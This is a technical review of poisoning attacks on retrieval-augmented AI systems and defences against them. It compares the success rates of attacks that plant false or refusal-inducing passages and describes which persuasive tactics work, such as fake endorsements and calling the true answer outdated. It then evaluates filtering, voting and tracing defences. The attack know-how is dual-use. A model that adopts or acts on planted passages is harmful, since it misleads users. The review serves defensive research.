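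The best-known case comes from China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme in March 2026. At the broadcaster's request, an industry insider used commercial software to promote the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how the software produced reviews by fictional consumers and endorsements by non-existent experts. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) reports that more than ten fake articles were enough for two AI models to rank the product highly within days. TechRepublic's *China Probe* quotes the software's operator describing the industry's work as poisoning AI. Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) reports that regulators and experts warned of "data poisoning" after the broadcast. The wider GEO industry, which includes legitimate work, was worth 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in China in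 2025, according to an estimate in Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*.

The lack of competing sources explains only part of this result. Nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so no genuine source could contradict its specifications. But the question was about health trackers in general, so it had to compete with real products that have many genuine reviews. The number of fake articles and the apparent agreement between their invented authors probably helped it rank so highly. To test whether wording also mattered, the broadcaster could have promoted a second invented tracker with the same number of articles, written plainly and without experts or customers.

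## How often fitted passages succeed

Attack success rates on the Natural Questions dataset alone range from 6% to 97%. Their average would mean little, because the studies differ in the attacker's goal, the number of planted passages, the competing evidence and the definition of success. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) removed some of these differences by running 13 attacks in one set-up. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) retested four older attacks alongside a new one.

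The table compares some of their results with those of other studies. "Retrieved" is the share of planted passages that reached the top five results, unless otherwise noted. "Standard" means the corpus that comes with the dataset.

| Attack and source | Goal | Passages per question | Corpus size | Model | Retrieved (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | False answer | 5 | 2.7 million | PaLM 2 | 96 | 97 |
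| PoisonedRAG, Chen and colleagues | False answer | 5 | Standard | Llama-3-8B | 97 | 74 |
| PoisonedRAG, Zhang and colleagues | False answer | 5 | Standard | GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 62 |
| PoisonedRAG, Qian | False answer | 1 | 361,000 | Llama-2-7B | 79 (top ten) | 48 |
| SilentRetrieval, Qian | False answer | 1 | 361,000 | Llama-2-7B | 77 | 58 |
| TabooRAG, Li and colleagues | Refusal | 1 | 2.7 million | GPT-5.2 | 82 | 76 |
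| PoisonedRAG, adapted, Li and colleagues | Refusal | 5 | 2.7 million | GPT-5.2 | 89 | 43 |
| MutedRAG, Li and colleagues | Refusal | 1 | 2.7 million | GPT-5.2 | 94 | 6 |

PoisonedRAG accounts for five of the eight rows, and its success rate at producing false answers ranges from 48% to 97%. In the first three rows, its passages made up nearly all of what was retrieved, so the drop from 97% to 62% came from the generator or the scoring rather than retrieval. Zhang and colleagues think their lower figure is probably due to the change of model. Qian changed several things at once, planting one passage instead of five, using invented target answers and having a language model judge the responses.

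### Separating retrieval from use

If an attack plants one passage per question, dividing its success rate by its retrieval rate gives a rough adoption rate. The table shows this calculation for Li and colleagues' results with GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions, with all figures as percentages.

| Attack | Retrieved | Attack success | Implied adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 82.4 | 76.3 | 93 |
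| False safety warning | 36.1 | 25.0 | 69 |
| AuthChain, adapted | 77.8 | 26.1 | 34 |
| Shafran and colleagues' attack | 96.3 | 21.5 | 22 |
| MutedRAG | 94.4 | 5.6 | 6 |

MutedRAG reached the generator more often than TabooRAG did, but it almost never affected GPT-5.2's output. The false safety warning failed because the retriever often did not select it. When it was selected, it worked about two-thirds of the time, though its overall success rate is close to that of Shafran and colleagues' attack.

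The division assumes that an attack never succeeds on a question for which the retriever missed the planted passage. More generally, if r is the retrieval rate, a the adoption rate and b the rate of apparent successes without the passage,

$$\text{ASR} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\text{ASR} - (1-r)\,b}{r}$$

Setting b to zero gives the highest possible value of a. For TabooRAG, adoption would fall from 93% to 90% if b were 10%. Even if GPT-5.2 had refused every question for which the retriever missed the passage, adoption would be 71%. b is probably small, because Li and colleagues excluded questions that the model could not answer without an attack. The two rates also have to cover the same questions. They seem to, because the retrieval rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers out of 108, the number of questions GPT-5.2 could answer.

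Li and colleagues also tested TabooRAG on other retrieval systems, which added keyword search, a reranker or both. Its retrieval rate ranged from 81% to 98%, but the implied adoption rate stayed between 88% and 94%, so retrieval and adoption were nearly independent in this case.

In SilentRetrieval, the attacker starts with the genuine passage that ranks highest for the question and uses the retriever's parameters to change some of its words, so that it will still rank well after a false sentence is added. A limit on how unpredictable the text can be keeps it readable. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the passage's style.

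Qian reports a retrieval rate of 84.6% and a success rate of 57.5%, but the retrieval rate counts the top ten results and the generator read only five. The top-five rate is 76.8%, which implies an adoption rate of 75%. That is probably too high, because the judge still counted 21.3% of responses as successes when Qian left out the false claim. The claim therefore added only about 36 points. The 21.3% is not a stable background rate either, because a passage that contained the claim but had not gone through the first stage succeeded only 14.7% of the time.

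### Corpus size and accurate competitors

A larger corpus protects a system only modestly. When Qian enlarged the corpus from 100,000 to 21 million Wikipedia passages, SilentRetrieval's success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%, about eight points for each tenfold increase. Its top-ten retrieval rate fell from 86.4% to 74.2%. Success fell by 31% of its initial value and retrieval by only 14%, so the generator probably also used the planted passages less often when it received them. Tests on very small indexes, such as ToxicRAG's, which held little more than 200 passages, may overstate what an attacker would achieve against a large collection.

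The content of the other passages matters much more. Zhang and colleagues built two enriched versions of each dataset by adding a medium or large number of texts that gave the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, followed in brackets by the percentage of planted passages that the retriever returned.

| Attack | Standard corpus | Medium addition | Large addition |
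|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 (96) | 11 (48) | 3 (19) |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89 (86) | 14 (7) | 0 (0) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88 (95) | 50 (40) | 20 (17) |

In the benchmark, the CorruptRAG template failed mainly because it wasn't retrieved. The benchmark added correct texts but kept the limit at five retrieved passages, so the correct texts could displace the template. In the attack's original tests, researchers also added correct texts but doubled the limit to ten passages, and the template succeeded on 80% of questions.

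The other two attacks show the effect of wording. With the medium addition, the retriever returned slightly fewer of the rewritten CorruptRAG passages than of PoisonedRAG's, but the rewritten version succeeded more than four times as often. Explaining why the correct answer is out of date helps an attacker most when the correct answer is also in the generator's input.

Genuine text protects better when it states the correct answer directly. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave six models one poisoned passage and varied the number of genuine passages beside it. Adding more of the retriever's top-ranked passages hardly improved the answers, but adding passages that a language model had written to state the correct answer directly improved them considerably. For the *Mission: Impossible* question, one sentence crediting Lalo Schifrin with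 the theme would probably help more than several paragraphs about the series.

### Retrieval depth, retrievers and databases

Retrieving more passages makes a poisoned one more likely to appear, but it also brings in more passages that contradict it. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, most attacks on the standard Natural Questions corpus stayed effective when the retriever returned as many as 30 passages, because few of the extra passages contained the correct answer. In the enriched corpora, retrieving more passages brought in more poisoned ones and more correct ones, and most attacks became no more effective.

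Retrieving more passages weakens some attacks but strengthens others. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from five to ten and kept the number of planted ones at five, success fell from 84% to 54% for the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, but only from 74% to 67% for the black-box version. TabooRAG became more successful as Li and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from one to ten. Genuine passages rarely address its invented warnings, so retrieving more of them does little to counter the attack.

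Pereira and colleagues tried to measure such influences together. They tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three depths, three arrangements of databases, four ways of splitting documents and two generators. The attacker planted encyclopedia-style passages that opened with the question and a false answer. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the average result.

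The choice of generator had the largest effect on attack success, which was 16.9 percentage points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout. Replacing BM25 with a retriever that follows links between documents lowered success by 14.3 points, and replacing it with a dense retriever lowered it by 7.3. Adding a clean second copy of the database lowered success by 4.4 points, while poisoning that copy as well raised it by 6.2. The number of passages retrieved was not among the five strongest influences on success, although retrieving five instead of two made a poisoned passage 9.2 points more likely to appear. The settings for splitting documents made almost no difference.

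Gpt-oss-120b declined to answer 8.0 points less often than Llama 4 Scout and answered correctly 8.8 points less often. So about half of its greater vulnerability came from answering where Llama 4 Scout would have abstained. An operator who counts only false answers might prefer the model that declines more often, but it would leave users without an answer more often.

These estimates don't transfer easily to other systems. The effect of the retriever depended heavily on the dataset, and the study used just 100 pairs of matched questions and one style of poisoned passage. A retriever that does well against passages stuffed with the question's words may do less well against other kinds of poisoned passage.

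### System prompts and stronger models

An operator's instructions to the generator can change the result as much as the choice of retriever. Su and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with a sceptical one, which told the model to use its own judgement if the passages seemed wrong or misleading. For each question, they planted five poisoned passages in the Natural Questions corpus and retrieved ten passages with Contriever. They scored the answers with F1, which measures correctness from 0 to 100, so their results are not attack success rates.

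The sceptical prompt raised GPT-4's score from 45 to 70, GPT-4o's from 68 to 83 and Claude 3.5's from 76 to 85. Llama-3-8B's score rose only from 25 to 28, and GPT-3.5's fell from 41 to 39. A prompt that told models to trust the passages fully made poisoning more damaging. These are old models, but a plausible explanation for the pattern is that a sceptical prompt helps only if the model learned enough in training to identify the false answer. If so, it should help least with recent or private information, which is where operators most need retrieval.

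Even with the sceptical prompt, the models did worse with poisoned passages than with no retrieval. Extra caution can also help blocking attacks. Li and colleagues found that a safety-focused prompt made some models refuse more often.

Stronger models are not consistently harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on the standard Natural Questions corpus, and black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 54% of questions with GPT-4o, 62% with GPT-4.1 and 76% with Gemini 2.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they single out for its resistance, mostly resisted instructions. A direct prompt injection succeeded on 65% of questions with Claude, compared with 83% to 94% with the other nine models. The CorruptRAG template, which gives no instruction, succeeded on 85% with both Claude and GPT-4o.

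What a model learned in training offers some protection when a fact is very well established. Qian attributes about 18% of SilentRetrieval's failures to this protection and gives the speed of light as an example of such a fact.

### How researchers count a success

The scoring method alone can change an attack's success rate by 30 points. With Llama-2-7B, SilentRetrieval succeeded 68.9% of the time when Qian counted every response that contained the false answer. The rate fell to 57.5% when GPT-4 judged whether each response endorsed the answer, and to 38.9% when the model also had to endorse it across three rewordings of the question. The lowest figure is the most relevant to an attacker who can't predict a user's exact words.

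String matching can also understate the success rate. For black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, Chen and colleagues measured 76% with string matching and 82% when people checked the responses. People can recognise paraphrases that string matching misses, and the prompt asked for short phrases, which leave a model little room to mention a claim and then reject it. Rejected claims are a bigger problem with longer answers, as in Dahal and Xiong's tests. Chen and colleagues also counted a response that named two attackers' answers as a success for both, even though a user might read it as uncertainty.

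### Several attackers and one question

When a question is worth attacking, such as which product to buy or which candidate to support, more than one attacker is likely to target it. Chen and colleagues simulated this competition by choosing two or more of seven attack methods at random and assigning each a different false answer to the same question. They rotated the answers among the methods so that none gained from having an easier one.

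The table shows the percentage success rates of four of the methods. GASLITE tunes text to a retriever's parameters, and AdvDecoding generates readable text that also scores well with the retriever. For the last column, the researchers put each method's best passage directly into the retrieved text.

| Attack | Alone | Against rivals | With retrieval guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87 | 58 | 74 |
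| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84 | 12 | 73 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74 | 8 | 61 |
| AdvDecoding | 49 | 11 | 42 |

Black-box PoisonedRAG easily beat AdvDecoding when each attacked alone, but lost when both attacked the same question. Judging by the last column, its passages were still more effective on the generator, but AdvDecoding's took more of the five retrieved places. Competition leaves fewer places for each attacker, so ranking high matters more. This favours attackers who fit their text to the retriever over those who fit it only to the generator.

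Success also depends on when an attacker plants a passage relative to a rival. In a test of only 20 questions, attackers using a method called ContentPoison succeeded on 10% of questions when they and a rival planted passages at the same time, on none when they went first, and on 40% when they went second and could see the rival's text. Going second did not help attackers using weaker methods overcome GASLITE.

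Users can still get false answers often when each attacker has a low success rate, because a rival's success also produces a false answer. Success rates against rivals measure which attacker wins, so they don't show how often the system answers correctly.

### How much the wording adds

To isolate the effect of fitting a passage to a model's preferences, researchers need to compare it with a plain passage that makes the same claim and reaches the generator equally often. Few studies include such a passage, but several include a close equivalent. The table shows by how many percentage points each change to a passage raised or lowered its success rate with the generator.

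| Change to the passage | Source | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an endorsement, with three correct documents per forgery | Chang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | +26 to +44 |
| Calling the correct answer outdated | Zhang and colleagues | Ten models | +18 to +31 |
| Stating the answer plainly instead of adding detail | Li, Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 | +11 to +13 |
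| Fitting the false claim to the passage's style | Qian | Llama-2-7B | +3 |
| Using the model's own words instead of a person's | Chen, Jin and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | −1 to +1 |
| Putting the question in front | Zheng and colleagues | Probably GPT-3.5 | −5 to +1 |

The second row compares the rewritten CorruptRAG with black-box PoisonedRAG on the standard Natural Questions corpus. The retriever returned 95% of CorruptRAG's passages and 96% of PoisonedRAG's, so nearly all of the difference in success came from the generator. The gap was smaller on some other datasets, and only five points on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The fourth row shows Qian's comparison between a sentence written to suit each passage and the best of several fixed templates, with the rest of the passage kept the same.

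The changes that made a large difference all altered the passage's content. They gave the model a reason to discount the correct answer, cited an authority for the false one, or stated the false one more clearly. Changes to style alone made little or no difference. This is much stronger evidence that models are susceptible to certain kinds of argument than that they favor certain kinds of prose. A careful person who couldn't check the sources might also give weight to a correction or an official endorsement.

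Wording also matters more when the poisoned passage competes with more correct texts. With the standard corpus, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions and the rewritten CorruptRAG on 88%, so PoisonedRAG's simpler passages achieved about 70% of CorruptRAG's success rate. With the medium addition of correct texts, the rates fell to 11% and 50%, and that share fell to 22%. An attacker therefore hardly needs to fit passages to the model's preferences when the system finds little accurate evidence, but most of the remaining success depends on this fitting when such evidence is plentiful. The comparison understates the total effect of wording, because PoisonedRAG's passages already repeat the question and answer it directly.

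A plain version is harder to define for blocking attacks, because a passage about the *Mission: Impossible* theme with no sign of danger contains no claim that could lead a model to refuse. TabooRAG's high adoption rate shows that the attack works, but there is no rate for a neutral passage to compare it with.

### How current the figures are

Most of these results come from models well behind those in use in December 2026. Qian tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and early versions of Mistral and Qwen. The newest models Zhang and colleagues tested were of the same generation as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and Chen and colleagues extended their tests to Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Li and colleagues used the most recent models in this comparison, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The strongest public models are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

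Many current models also work as agents that may search several times before answering, while most of these tests retrieved passages once. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were much less effective when a system decided whether to search, and somewhat less effective when it rewrote each question using the earlier conversation. But agents that looked up past solutions in a poisoned memory remained highly vulnerable.

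GPT-5.2 was much less vulnerable than Llama-3-8B to MutedRAG but more vulnerable to TabooRAG, so scaling down an attack's success rate on older models doesn't reliably predict its rate on newer ones.

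## Defences against fitted passages

A defence can act when someone adds a document, when the retriever returns it, when the generator reads it, or after a user reports a bad answer. The defences that need the fewest resources are filters that screen passages one at a time for odd text or embedded instructions. They work on crude attacks but miss fluent false statements, which contain neither.

### Filters for odd text and hidden instructions

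Perplexity filters measure how surprising a text is to a language model. For a passage d with words w₁ to wₙ,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Strings of tuned nonsense have high perplexity. Li and colleagues found that passages from MutedRAG and from Shafran and colleagues' attack had much higher perplexity than genuine text, while the scores of TabooRAG's passages overlapped with those of genuine passages.

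Fluent poisoned passages can look more normal than genuine ones. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites the PoisonedRAG experiments, in which a perplexity filter had an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned passage looks more suspicious than a random genuine one, so at 0.25 the genuine passage looked more suspicious three times out of four. An operator could flag unusually smooth text instead, but that would penalise well-edited pages. Filters for exact duplicates removed nothing, because a language model had worded each poisoned passage differently.

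Li and colleagues tested six further defences against TabooRAG, an attack whose passages make a harmless question look dangerous. The table shows how often, in per cent, the attack still stopped GPT-5.2 from answering.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Rephrasing the question | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Prompt-Guard on all retrieved passages | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
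| Checking passages for relevance | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
| Checking each refusal a second time | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |
| Plausibility check before indexing | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| Fake-news classifier before indexing | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

No defence worked well on all three datasets. Rephrasing helped on MS MARCO, perhaps because the new wording no longer matched the planted passage, but it did almost nothing on the other two. The fake-news classifier cut attack success by 23 points on Natural Questions and 18 on HotpotQA. It barely helped on MS MARCO, whose varied web queries probably led to passages that read less like news. The relevance check has a weakness, since the attacker writes the passage to be relevant.

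Attacks succeeded slightly more often against some defences, though the increases are small enough to be due to chance. Filters that screen everything retrieved can throw out genuine passages and keep the planted one, which leaves the model with less reason to answer.

Li and colleagues told the writing model to avoid instructions, but they did not revise the passages to get past the other checks. An attacker who did might get better results than these figures show.

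### Comparing passages with one another

A poisoned passage may look normal by itself but differ from the other passages retrieved with it. GRADA, a defence by Zheng and colleagues, links the retrieved passages in a graph, with stronger links between more similar texts, and ranks each passage by its connections. A passage written to resemble the question often has little in common with the genuine ones, so it ranks lower. In tests with existing attacks, GRADA cut their success on Natural Questions by up to 80% with little loss of accuracy. An attacker could respond by planting several passages that resemble each other, or by starting from a genuine passage, as SilentRetrieval does.

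RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A persuasive passage can't discredit the others, because the model never reads them together. This removes much of the advantage of CorruptRAG and AuthChain, which depend on outweighing accurate text in the same prompt.

Isolation also makes a guarantee possible. It takes the form that, for a given question, the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as no more than m of the retrieved passages are poisoned. RobustRAG combines answers in more elaborate ways, but a plain vote shows the logic. If v₁ passages support the correct answer and v₂ support the runner-up, each poisoned passage can remove one correct vote and add one false vote. The correct answer is therefore safe when

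$$v_1 - v_2 > 2m$$

Suppose the retriever returns five genuine passages about the *Mission: Impossible* theme, and each names Lalo Schifrin as the composer. The margin is five votes, so Schifrin still wins if poisoned passages replace two of them. If one passage crediting John Williams replaces a genuine one, Schifrin wins four to one. If three do, Williams wins three to two, however good the remaining genuine passages are.

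Zhang and colleagues found that real evidence is usually sparser. If two passages name the correct composer and three name none, one poisoned passage could replace a correct one and force a tie, so a plain vote would guarantee nothing.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare groups of passages instead of single answers. Their system embeds every possible group of n passages, finds the group at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of all groups, and gives the generator a weighted average of that group's embeddings in place of its text. For K retrieved passages, the method relies on a majority of the groups being free of poison:

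$$\binom{K-m}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Five passages make ten pairs. With one poisoned passage, six pairs are clean, so the condition holds. It fails with two poisoned passages, which leave three clean pairs, and with three, which leave only one. Larger groups tolerate fewer poisoned passages. The main experiments used groups of three from eight passages, for which the condition allows one poisoned passage. A plain majority of eight single passages would allow three.

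The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which poisoning can shift the averaged embedding, but does not ensure that the answer is correct. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which leaves room for a large change in meaning. The argument that the method selects a clean group also depends on the assumption that groups with a poisoned passage lie measurably apart from most clean ones.

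The measured results are better than the guarantee suggests. The table shows results for Mistral-7B with one PoisonedRAG passage among eight, in per cent.

| Defence | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, attack success | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 46 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG | 66 | 9 | 56 | 24 |
| PRA-RAG | 62 | 1 | 37 | 3 |

PRA-RAG blocked more attacks, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers, especially on HotpotQA. PRA-RAG was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions compared with 27 for RobustRAG, which has to generate an answer for every passage.

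In another test, Tan and colleagues poisoned four of 20 retrieved passages. With groups of five, only 28% of the groups are clean, so the guarantee's condition fails. The attack still succeeded on no more than 2% of questions, so something other than the guarantee must have protected the system. Averaging may reduce the influence of any single passage, or the attack may be poorly suited to this design. Tan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. RobustRAG's guarantee covers such attackers by definition, up to its limit on poisoned passages.

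### Weighing new evidence against an earlier answer

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for web search, where both the evidence and the attacks change over time. The defence takes into account the system's earlier conclusions, which voting on a single set of search results does not.

RADAR first has the model write a short answer from each passage alone. A second model, trained to recognise when one statement implies or contradicts another, compares the answers in pairs. The system then marks each passage as reliable (yᵢ = 1) or unreliable (yᵢ = 0) so as to minimise the total cost

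$$E(y) = \sum_i \big[y_i F_i + (1-y_i) S_i\big] + \sum_{i<j} M_{ij}\,|y_i - y_j|$$

Fᵢ is high when a passage's answer contradicts well-supported answers. Sᵢ is high when the answer agrees with many others and the passage ranks near the top. Mᵢⱼ measures how much two answers agree, so the last term penalises keeping one and rejecting the other. A standard graph-cut algorithm finds the exact minimum.

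The previous answer joins the network as an extra item. RADAR updates the belief that it still holds from a prior π and the new passages' average support L:

$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

An answer with a prior of 0.8 and new support of 0.2 falls to 0.5. A single planted passage therefore cannot easily overturn a well-supported answer, but a real change that many pages report can.

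RADAR reduced attack success on news questions from 57% to 11% and raised accuracy from 38% to 70% when DeepSeek was the generator and a false passage was at the top of ten results. On 500 questions whose answers changed over the years, with 50 results each, it reduced attack success from 53% to 18%. The memory also helped when there was no attack, raising accuracy on the changing questions from 54% to 74%. RADAR's main drawback is that it takes about 21 seconds per question for ten passages and 87 seconds for 50, compared with 2 seconds for an undefended system.

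More planted text weakens RADAR. When Chen and colleagues put injected instructions in the top two of ten results, the attack succeeded 30% of the time, up from 11% with one result. It also succeeded 30% of the time when they put instructions in the top three of 50 results, only 6% of the passages. RADAR gives more weight to high-ranking passages, which probably helps the attack succeed.

RADAR can fail even without an attack. Many pages about the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize led the model to name only Maria Ressa, and RADAR rejected the full answer, which also included Dmitry Muratov. In a case with a planted passage, the passage ranked above the only page that reported a new winner of a football title, and RADAR discarded the correct page and kept its old answer.

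Chen and colleagues tested one attack designed to evade the defence. It produced ambiguous answers, such as "A or B", so that the comparison model would find no contradiction. The success rate changed by no more than three percentage points. The baseline figures match those for injected instructions, so the test provides little evidence about false statements. It also did not target RADAR's main weakness, its assumption that correct answers form the largest group.

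### Layers that share a weakness

Combining several defences should help if an attacker has to beat all of them. TriShieldRAG has three layers. The first scores each document for repetitive wording and suspicious patterns, such as a copy of the exact question. The second ranks the retrieved passages by source, agreement with one another and relevance. The third asks Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 to answer and requires two of the three to agree. If no two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages and tries once more.

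Mohanty and colleagues tested it on PoisonedRAG passages and on an adapted version with the same false text but an ordinary title and no question. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79 | 1 |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56 | 62 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86 | 85 |

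The first layer had provided nearly all the protection. Each original passage scored exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking, only because it contained the question. Without the question, all 500 passages got through. The other layers then gave no protection on HotpotQA and made matters worse on Natural Questions.

In Mohanty and colleagues' own figures for an undefended Natural Questions system, dropping the question lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 56%, probably because the retriever selected fewer of the passages, although they write that the attacker loses nothing by this change. The first layer therefore forces an attacker to give up a useful retrieval cue, with almost no loss of speed for the system. By these figures, an operator would have done better to use it alone than with the other two layers, which can require six model calls per question.

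The later layers failed together because both judge the retrieved passages as a group. Poisoned passages that make the same claim share many words, so they can look more consistent than genuine ones. This happened once poisoned passages made up about 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions and about 56% on MS MARCO. The system then tended to discard the genuine passages when the models disagreed.

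In a test that bypassed the first layer, the attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one of the five passages was poisoned, 60% when three were, and 99% when all five were. Agreement among the models was also highest with five poisoned passages, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using models from three companies gives little independent protection when they all read the same text. Processing each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, matters more than using different models.

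### Controlling who can add documents

Access rules and checks on provenance (the record of where a document came from and who changed it) don't depend on wording, so a better-written passage can't get round them. A company might let only named staff edit its manuals, require a second person to approve changes, and sign approved files so that the system can detect tampering. These measures slow down updates, and they suit a private collection much better than the open web.

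A provenance score helps only if the labels are right. In TriShieldRAG, a document's source counts for 45% of its trust score, and a passage stays if its total is at least 0.35. A correctly labelled trusted document scores at least 0.45, so the system never drops it at this stage. But a planted passage from an unknown source starts with 0.225 and needs only 0.125 more from relevance and agreement, which a fitted passage can easily get. Mohanty and colleagues had labelled the poisoned documents as poisoned, which gave the defence a large and unrealistic advantage, but it still failed against the adapted attack.

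They propose limiting how many passages one source can supply, but did not test this. In the *Mission: Impossible* example, such a limit would give an attacker with one website a single vote in five, however many pages the site had. The limit would have to apply to owners rather than web addresses, because an attacker can register new addresses cheaply.

Insiders are harder to stop. Mohanty and colleagues describe research on an employee with valid access who changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit hardly changes the document's embedding, so comparing embeddings won't reveal it. The proposed defence extracts the numbers and checks them against several official sources. Operators also have to clear stored answers after removing a poisoned document, or the system may keep repeating them.

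### Weighing sources and removing persuasive wording

Chen and colleagues describe RA-RAG, a system that estimates how reliable sources are and weights their votes accordingly. If a film archive has a weight of 3 and two unknown websites have a weight of 1 each, the archive outvotes them by three to two. An attacker could respond by running an accurate website for months before planting a false claim.

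Training can teach a generator to use credibility more sensibly. Schuster and colleagues' training against repetition is an example, though it dealt with duplicate tables rather than persuasive prose. Such training can help against poisoning only if the system supplies the source label separately from the passage, because an attacker can name any institution in the text.

Rewriting every passage in a uniform style would probably offer little protection, because a rewrite that keeps the full meaning also keeps the most effective cues, such as a false endorsement or a claim that the old answer is outdated.

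Some defences go further and discard most of the wording. After its first answer to a question, RADAR's final step uses only the short answers drawn from the passages it kept. A passage's claim that other sources repeat an old error would usually disappear, leaving only its answer, "John Williams". PRA-RAG's averaging removes the wording entirely. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the selected passages as ordinary text, attacks succeeded on 9% of Natural Questions, compared with 1% when they gave it the average instead. On HotpotQA, averaging reduced attack success from 11% to 3%, but it also reduced accuracy from 41% to 37%. Averaging blurs facts as well as rhetoric, so the comparison can't show how much of the protection came from removing persuasive wording.

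The same step can remove the explanation from a true correction. A passage about Pluto's reclassification would become "Pluto is a dwarf planet", which would count as one vote against all the older documents the retriever returned.

### Tracing a bad answer

When prevention fails, operators need to find the text responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which looks for the exact words within a passage. During normal use, the system records which passages went into each prompt. After someone flags an answer as wrong, RAGCharacter picks out suspicious stretches of text, masks them one at a time and runs the question again after each. If the bad answer disappears, the masked text was probably the cause. Dahal and Xiong's removal test works the same way with whole passages.

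The operator can then delete one false sentence and keep the accurate text around it. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models. Cui and Liu tested it on two question sets, five kinds of attack and six models. Of the methods compared, it had the best overall balance between finding the poisoned words and not wrongly flagging others.

RAGCharacter depends on somebody noticing the error, so it doesn't protect the first user. Its search could also fail if planted passages repeat a claim, because it masks one stretch of text at a time. If two passages both credit John Williams, masking only one may leave the answer unchanged. Cui and Liu recognise that several passages can jointly support an answer, and say tracing should ideally keep working against attackers who adapt.

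### Answering despite a false warning

Blocking attacks need a different test, because the genuine passages rarely contradict the planted warning. Li and colleagues' second check on refusals failed because the planted passage gave a plausible reason to refuse. A useful check would have to leave that passage out.

Reading passages separately might do this automatically. A model that sees only the fake court order about the *Mission: Impossible* theme would probably decline to name the composer. RADAR discards passages that produce no useful answer, so that passage would not reach the final step. Li and colleagues did not test TabooRAG against such a defence, but Tan and colleagues tested PRA-RAG against Shafran and colleagues' blocking attack, which succeeded in at most 8% of cases across six models and three datasets.

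A defence that discards every passage that leads to a refusal would also discard justified warnings. If a user asks how to combine two cleaning products, the one page with a warning that the mixture gives off poisonous gas may be the most important result.

A safer approach is to check whether the question itself is dangerous by asking it again without any documents after a refusal. If the model still refuses on safety grounds, the refusal stands. If it answers or says it doesn't know, a document probably caused the refusal, and the system can remove the passages one at a time to find which. For five passages this takes six extra runs, but only after a refusal.

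The system would then check the warning's source. It should keep a warning from a poison centre or a drug regulator, even if no other passage mentions the danger. If the warning came from an unverified page, the system could name Lalo Schifrin and add that one source claims a legal restriction. The search for a single cause could still fail if several warnings were planted, so the system would also need to test passages from the same source together.
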